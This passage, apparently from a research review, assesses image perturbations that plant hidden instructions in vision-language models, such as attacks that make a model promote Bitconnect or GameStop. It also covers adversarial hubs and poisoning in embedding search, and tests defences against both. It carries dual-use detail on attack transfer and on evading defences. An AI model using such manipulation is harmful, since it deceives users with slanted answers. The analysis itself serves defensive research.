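Independent evidence supports the first half of the conjecture, that visual training can weaken instruction-following. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) built LLaVA-style models and asked them to classify texts using specified labels, some of them arbitrary or reversed. After training on LLaVA's standard visual data, the models followed these instructions less well than the original language models did. They often gave the right label but put it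 in a full sentence when told to write one word. Adding 5,000 examples with explicit format instructions, about 3 percent of the training data, reduced the problem. However, the test covers only labels and format. Text-only training without format instructions also weakened instruction-following, so the images themselves may not be the cause.

The evidence on languages is more directly relevant. Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024), in *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?*, asked questions in 14 languages with either an image or a written description of it. For the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5, using the image instead of the description lowered the chance of a reply in the right language by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on the test set.

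The researchers could partly undo this without retraining. They took the difference between the model's internal activity for a sentence in the desired language and for the same sentence in English, and added it at an intermediate layer as the model wrote its answer. On the same model, this cut the average loss from 17.5 points to 10.3, so at least some of the ability to answer in other languages survives visual training. That makes the conjecture more plausible for Spanish and French. But translating the training data into Chinese or German made the problem worse, so English training examples may not be the whole cause, although poor translations might also explain the result.

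None of this evidence applies well to the advertisement images, which the researchers trained on answers that ended with a sentence about Bitconnect. A model can learn to add such a sentence without recovering a lost skill.

### Do the answers still fit the picture?

To check the second condition, Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge whether each answer was relevant to the image and answered the question. By this measure, about 96 percent of answers for the images with hidden instructions passed, compared with 98 to 100 percent for the original images and none for the jailbreak images. The jailbreak perturbations had the same limit of 32/255 on pixel changes, so the answers stay on topic because of training on relevant answers rather than because the changes are small.

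The 96 percent figure includes answers on which the attack had no effect. On LLaVA, only 5 percent of answers had the negative tone the attacker wanted, so the attack failed in nearly all the relevant answers in that test. The researchers report how often answers met each condition but not how often they met both, though a minimum can be calculated from their figures. If about 4 percent of MiniGPT-4's answers in the Bitconnect test were irrelevant, then at least 47 percent of all answers both promoted Bitconnect and addressed the question. For the more successful objectives, most of the successes therefore seem to meet the definition.

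A second check measured how often each VLM accepted the original label as a description of the altered image. Compared with the unaltered images, the perturbation lowered acceptance somewhat for InstructBLIP (from 93 to 83 percent) and only a little for LLaVA (from 100 to 96 percent) and MiniGPT-4 (from 69 to 67 percent).

The results are less favourable when measured by image embeddings. On MiniGPT-4, altered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.58 to their originals, compared with 0.69 for ordinary edits such as compression and flipping, and 0.54 for unrelated images. The researchers acknowledge that their perturbations lose some of the image's content. The relevance check is still more useful, because the victim sees the answers rather than the embeddings.

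However, that check relies on a language model, ChatGPT, which also wrote the questions and the training answers and may be too generous to answers that resemble its own. Relevance is also a lower standard than accuracy or plausibility, as the apple example shows. The researchers did not study human readers, and they leave open whether people would find the slanted answers plausible or persuasive.

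### Smaller changes and newer models

People may also notice the perturbation itself, since 32/255 is a fairly high limit. Halving the limit to 16/255 on MiniGPT-4 reduced the rate of positive answers from 44 percent to 26 percent, compared with 18 percent for the original images. The rate of negative answers fell less, from 33 percent to 27 percent, compared with 16 percent for the originals.

The researchers also tried limiting the total change to the image (its $L_2$ norm) instead of the change to each colour value. A limit of 6, which earlier research found less noticeable than 16/255, gave 25 percent positive and 20 percent negative answers. Raising the limit to 24 gave 83 percent positive answers, more than the 61 percent from a written instruction. These tests therefore do not show that the attack can be both strong and hard to see.

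All three VLMs date from 2023, and current models are far more capable. Better instruction-following would eliminate many of the weak baselines in the comparison, but it would not necessarily make the models harder to attack through images.

In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) attacked newer open models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, with a perturbation limit of only 8/255. Their images made the model give a fixed message when the user raised a chosen topic, but left its other answers normal. For example, the model would recommend GameStop to a user who asked which shares to buy. Some attacks still worked after more than 25 unrelated exchanges, although Qwen3-VL was generally more resistant than Qwen2.5-VL.

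This is good evidence that a picture can also turn newer open models against an honest user. The attacker's message is fixed, so the experiment doesn't test the subtler control of tone and slant. Schlarmann and Hein had four people review a sample of replies from successful attacks. The reviewers agreed that the attacker's message was present where the automatic check had found it, and rated 95 percent of the ordinary replies helpful. They knew what to look for, so this is weak evidence of whether an unsuspecting user would notice the attack or believe the advice.

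## Tests on closed systems and of defences

Zhang and colleagues also tried each of their three attacks on a commercial system whose parameters they did not know. They misled Amazon's Titan embedding fairly often and a Pinecone search application sometimes, but barely affected OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Amazon's Titan

Titan is an embedding model that Amazon sells as an online service. Zhang and colleagues tried to give 50 photographs false labels, keeping changes to each one within the usual limit of 16/255 and making at most 100,000 queries per photograph.

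Sending queries alone worked on 15 of the 50 photographs (30 percent). The hybrid attack, which first prepares an illusion on public models, worked on 21 (42 percent). With so small a sample, the hybrid attack's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 55 percent, and its advantage could be due to chance.

The hybrid version of the attack cost about $1.08 per photograph, based on an average of 18,000 queries at Amazon's price of $0.00006 per image. The same number of queries to Google's Gemini Pro embedding would have cost about $45 at the price the paper gives. The researchers don't report whether Amazon noticed thousands of nearly identical images from one customer.

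These illusions were also weaker than those made with full access to a model. Their average similarity to the false labels was 0.42, slightly below the 0.47 between ordinary photographs and their correct labels. To save money, the researchers stopped each run once the classifier made the intended mistake. When they did the same with ImageBind, without looking at its parameters, they fooled the classifier 98 percent of the time, but the image generator never produced a picture whose top label was the attacker's. When they used all 100,000 queries, the generator produced such a picture 38 percent of the time. The Titan result is therefore good evidence that the illusions can fool labelling, but applications that need a closer match may be harder to fool.

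### Transfer between related models

Only 3 percent of the illusions prepared on public models fooled Titan without further queries. Between related open models, transfer was far more successful.

ImageBind is based on a version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer (ViT), while AudioCLIP is based on a version that uses an older design, ResNet-50. The table shows how often illusions and universal hubs worked on a model the attacker had not used to make them. The researchers made each hub using all three of the other models in the table.

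| Target model | Illusions made on OpenCLIP (ViT) | Illusions made on OpenCLIP (ResNet-50) | Hubs made on the other three models (R@1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 100% | 0% | 76.9% |
| OpenCLIP (ViT) | – | 0% | 76.2% |
| AudioCLIP | 1% | 88% | 0.2% |
| OpenCLIP (ResNet-50) | 0% | – | 0.1% |

Whether an illusion transfers to another model depends on that model's family. An attacker who doesn't know the family can prepare one illusion on both OpenCLIP versions. Illusions made this way worked on ImageBind every time and on AudioCLIP 90 percent of the time. However, the AudioCLIP figures are for a partly trained version that was still close to CLIP, and illusions did not transfer to the finished model.

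In the hubs paper, Zhang and colleagues also attribute the difference between 76.9 and 0.2 percent to shared architecture. ImageBind keeps the core image encoder of OpenCLIP (ViT), so a hub made partly on that model was made on nearly the same encoder. This explains the success on ImageBind better than the failure on AudioCLIP, because the models used to attack AudioCLIP also included a related one, OpenCLIP (ResNet-50). AudioCLIP's further training may have changed it too much for a hub to transfer, since a hub has to outrank the right image for many captions at once, but the paper does not test this.

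The 76.9 percent figure therefore applies to an attacker who already has a close copy of the target's image encoder. Zhang and colleagues argue that most deployed systems use one of a few encoders, so attackers can often guess the right family. This is plausible, but they give no figures to support it.

Attackers without a related public model did much worse. Using 100,000 queries to the target, they could make a hub that ranked first for 0.7 to 5.0 percent of captions, depending on the model, and in the top ten for 15 to 23 percent.

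An attacker may also have no sample of what users type. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by making universal hubs from other collections of captions and trying them on the MS COCO captions. Public text is a useful substitute for real queries only if it describes similar things. Hubs made from video captions ranked first 35.8 percent of the time, compared with 85.1 percent for hubs made from MS COCO captions. The rate was 10.6 percent with captions of sounds and 4.8 percent with text from the bird collection.

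### Pinecone's image search

Pinecone sells a vector database, which stores embeddings and finds those nearest to a query. It also publishes an example application for image-to-image search, which uses its own variant of CLIP. Zhang and colleagues made hubs on OpenCLIP (ViT) and added them, one at a time, to a collection of 200 bird photographs in this application.

The average hub ranked first for 7.5 percent of the 5,724 image queries and in the top five for 31.7 percent. An item ranked at random among 201 would come first for about 0.5 percent and in the top five for about 2.5 percent. The correct bird ranked first for 24.5 percent of queries, down slightly from 25.4 percent.

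The paper calls this result comparable to its earlier simulations. That is fair for first place, where hubs reached 4.1 percent with full access to OpenCLIP (ViT), but the top-five rate in that simulation was 61.0 percent, nearly twice the rate in this test. The test also used a tutorial application with a small collection, so it doesn't show what would happen in a customer's shop or photo library. However, it used image queries, the setting in which hubs did worst on open models, and the researchers did not try text queries on Pinecone's application.

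### GPT-4o

Zhang and colleagues used one version of MiniGPT-4 to train images with hidden meta-instructions, then showed the images to five other models. This table gives the share of answers with the tone the attacker wanted, first for the original images and then for the altered ones.

| Target model | Positive: original | Positive: altered | Negative: original | Negative: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
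| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna, 7B) | 15% | 32% | 12% | 43% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2, 7B) | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| LLaVA | 13% | 47% | 3% | 12% |
| InstructBLIP | 11% | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 23% | 5% | 6% |

The images worked on all four open models, sometimes better than images trained on the target itself. For instance, the direct attack on InstructBLIP had produced negative answers only 18 percent of the time. One reason may be that the researchers saved ten versions of each altered image and reported whichever did best. An attacker who couldn't test the target couldn't select the best version this way.

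GPT-4o still hardly responded. The instruction to be positive slightly reduced the share of positive answers, and the instruction to be negative raised the share of negative answers by one percentage point. Neutral answers rose from 67 to 83 percent with the neutral instruction, but the model's answers were already mostly neutral, and a perturbation that only made the picture less clear might have had the same effect.

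The researchers suggest that OpenAI may process images in some unknown way before the model receives them, or that GPT-4o's encoder is too different from MiniGPT-4's. Their results don't show which explanation is correct. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was the only commercial model in this test, so the result is weak evidence about other commercial models, especially newer ones.

### Cleaning and checking images

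The simplest defence is to process every image before the model encodes it. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people rarely notice, and can remove much of a perturbation with it. It cut the success rate of illusions from 100 percent to 5 percent on ImageBind and 27 percent on AudioCLIP.

The researchers tested three defences against meta-instructions on MiniGPT-4. These were JPEG compression, adding random (Gaussian) noise to the image, and DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to reconstruct the image without the perturbation.

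| Image and defence | Positive answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 18% | 16% |
| Altered image, no defence | 44% | 33% |
| Altered image, JPEG | 23% | 10% |
| Altered image, DiffPure | 23% | 11% |
| Altered image, Gaussian noise | 66% | 32% |

JPEG compression and DiffPure brought the rates close to those for the original images. The paper describes the results for Gaussian noise as similar and concludes that all three defences block the attack, but its table contradicts this. With noise, positive answers rose from 44 to 66 percent. Even if that number is a misprint, the rate of negative answers barely changed, so the table gives no sign that noise helps.

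Another defence flips, blurs or compresses an image and checks whether its embedding changes only a little, as an ordinary photograph's should. On ImageBind, the average similarity between an image and its modified copies was 0.88 for ordinary photographs and 0.37 for illusions, a large enough difference to flag most of them. The same check looked promising for meta-instructions on MiniGPT-4 (0.86 against 0.61) and InstructBLIP (0.50 against 0.31). On LLaVA the averages were 0.45 and 0.40, and the scores overlapped so much that the check would often fail.

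The researchers got past some of these defences by adapting their attacks to them, so the figures above apply mainly to attackers who have not done so.

Cleaning also makes legitimate searches less accurate. In the hubs paper, common transformations such as compression, blurring and flipping reduced by an average of 14.1 percent the rate at which search systems ranked the right image first.

### Query-bank normalisation

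Search engineers already have ways to suppress natural hubs, and Zhang and colleagues tested one of the main ones, query-bank normalisation, against their own. The system keeps a bank of typical queries and lists every item that ranks at the top for at least one of them. If the best match for a new query $q$ is on this list, the system replaces the similarity $s_j$ between $q$ and each item $j$ with

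$$\frac{e^{\beta s_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta p_{jk}}}$$

Here $p_{j1}, p_{j2}, \dots$ are the item's similarities to the bank queries nearest to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. An item close to many bank queries has a large denominator, so it drops in rank.

Suppose $\beta$ is 20 and a hub has a similarity of 0.39 to the new query and to each of its nearest bank queries. The right photograph has a similarity of 0.31 to the new query but only 0.10 to its own nearest bank queries. The hub ranks higher on raw similarity. The correction favours items that are unusually close to this particular query, so the photograph's corrected score is $e^{20 \times (0.31-0.10)}$, or about 67, times the hub's.

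On MS COCO with ImageBind, the defence reduced the share of captions for which universal hubs ranked first (R@1) from 85.1 percent to 0, although the hubs still reached the top ten for 12.2 percent. With the defence, the right image ranked first for 49.7 percent of captions, slightly more than the 48.4 percent in a clean system without it, because the defence also suppresses natural hubs.

Hubs for one subject mostly remained effective after the correction. The R@1 of cluster-based hubs on their target captions fell only from 100 to 95.3 percent, and that of word-based hubs from 28.6 to 22.9 percent. The correction penalises such hubs much less because they are close to a narrow group of queries, while the bank represents queries in general. It even made the cluster-based hubs less conspicuous, cutting the share of unrelated captions for which they ranked first from 8.6 to 0.1 percent.

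The defence needs extra computation to keep the bank and the list up to date. A large service might need millions or billions of queries to represent what its users search for, and it would have to recalculate the similarities whenever someone added an item. If it did so only occasionally, a new hub could work unhindered until the next update. Zhang and colleagues tested the stricter version, which updates every time. A variant more than 100 times faster also kept universal hubs out of first place for most captions (R@1 of 3.3 percent), but the hubs still reached the top ten for 45.2 percent.

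### Why not train more robust models?

Developers could instead make the encoder less sensitive to perturbations. In adversarial training, they add altered images with the correct labels to the training data. For certified robustness, they prove that no change to the input below some limit can affect the output by more than a set amount.

In the illusions paper, Zhang and colleagues doubt that certification can solve the problem, because no single limit on the size of a change matches human perception. On a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, they show a change larger than 0.3 that leaves a picture looking much the same, and a smaller one that makes it look like something else. A limit that covers the first change would therefore also force the encoder to treat two different pictures as alike. This is a good argument against a complete guarantee, but a weaker one against a partial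 guarantee. A guarantee for changes up to 16/255, or about 0.06, would still force attackers to make larger changes, which people are more likely to notice.

Loss of accuracy is a more practical obstacle. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which robust contrastive training made models noticeably less accurate even on CIFAR, a basic test with small images. They expect a significant loss for multi-modal embeddings, where training data is sparser, but do not measure it.

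In the paper on meta-instructions, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this drawback may be why little research on robustness has reached real language models. In their view, the builders of these models "have not been interested in adversarial robustness", except in areas such as protection against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They did not survey developers about this. They also call for research on agents, since a slanted answer could do more direct damage if a model's output triggers a purchase or runs a program.

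### Later attacks on search systems

Other researchers have since found that hubs are a problem in text as well as in altered images and sounds. In July 2026, Deguchi and colleagues presented *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. They searched for a text that would score well on CLIPScore, which rates captions by their similarity to an image. One result begins with "today color photo" and soon turns into gibberish.

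On MS COCO, such texts had higher average scores than human captions on all ten models tested, with a separate text for each model. On a second collection, nocaps, they did so on only five, probably because the researchers had tuned them on MS COCO images. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* also reports that when a system searched for captions to match images, adding one hub text reduced the share of searches with a correct caption in first place from 50.5 to 44.2 percent on one model and from 70.4 to 41.1 percent on another. A person would spot the gibberish at once, unlike an altered image that looks ordinary.

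*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "black-hole" attack on databases of text embeddings. The attack inserts false embeddings near the centres of clusters, where there is almost no real data. The main tests added one false embedding for every 100 already in the database. With exact search, at least one false embedding then appeared in the top ten results for up to 94.4 percent of queries. On another collection, MSMARCO, the rate was as low as 46 percent.

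The attack needs much more access than Zhang's hubs do. It uses about 90,000 false entries, one percent of MSMARCO's roughly nine million, whereas a hub needs only a single altered image. The attacker also writes embeddings directly into the database, or publishes a dataset that already contains them, instead of uploading an image for the system to encode. Placing all the false embeddings at one overall centre was much less effective, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that hubs work poorly when queries and stored items are of the same kind.

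Li and colleagues found the same difficulty with methods that correct for natural hubs. One method kept search accurate, but the false entries still took 65 to 83 percent of the top-ten places. Another cut their share to between 2 and 12 percent, but search then returned only 59 to 77 percent of the correct top-ten results.

### Finding hubs before users do

A company can look for hubs and remove them instead of correcting every search. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source scanner that runs thousands of sample queries and records how often each item appears near the top. It compares each item's count with the median, because a few extreme hubs would distort an average. It also checks whether an item appears near the top for queries on many unrelated subjects.

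The researchers planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. At an alert budget of 0.2 percent, a person would review the ten most suspicious items in a collection, nine of which were planted hubs (90 percent recall). Reviewing 20 items found all ten. The planted hubs were embeddings that the researchers optimised directly, so the test doesn't show how well the scanner finds altered image files. The researchers also didn't test the scanner against attackers who try to avoid it.

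Hubs targeted at one subject were again harder to find. When the collection also contained 15 harmless hubs that attracted queries on every subject, a general scan limited to ten alerts found none of the ten targeted hubs. A scan using only queries on the right subject found them all, but a defender would have to run one for every subject an attacker might choose.

Detection can also fail because of how the sample queries are chosen. Li and colleagues tried a similar method, with queries drawn from the stored items. It worked well when the attacker had also used the stored items to place the false embeddings. On the HotpotQA collection, the false embeddings' share of the top ten results fell from 77 to 7 percent. When the attacker had used public collections of questions instead, the share fell only from 93 to 92 percent. The sample queries rarely reached the region of people's questions,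 which differs from that of the stored documents.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, screen each document before it enters a text search system, and use mostly real questions for the test. For a new document $d$ and $M$ test queries $q_j$, they calculate

$$h(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\cos(d,q_j)>\tau_j\big]$$

where $\tau_j$ is the similarity of the document that currently ranks tenth for $q_j$. The score is thus the share of test queries for which the newcomer would enter the top ten. In a collection of 100,000 documents, the system held back anything that would do so for more than about four of 5,571 queries. It caught all the optimised hubs in the main test, including those for one subject, and an average of 91 percent of hubs made from actual text. The check added about 3 percent to the time needed to process a document, so it avoids much of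 the cost of recalculating a whole query bank.

Pathak and Sharma conclude that one general check is enough, because a text hub that attracts queries on one subject also attracts an unusual number of others. This seems to contradict Habler and colleagues, but the two tests handle harmless natural hubs differently. Habler's general scan gave targeted hubs higher scores than nearly all ordinary items, but natural hubs filled its short list of alerts. Pathak and Sharma's system instead holds back every document that scores above a threshold, so it also stopped 86 percent of natural hubs, compared with about 1 percent of ordinary documents. Because the score cannot separate natural hubs from malicious ones, they propose that the operator check where each suspicious document came from.
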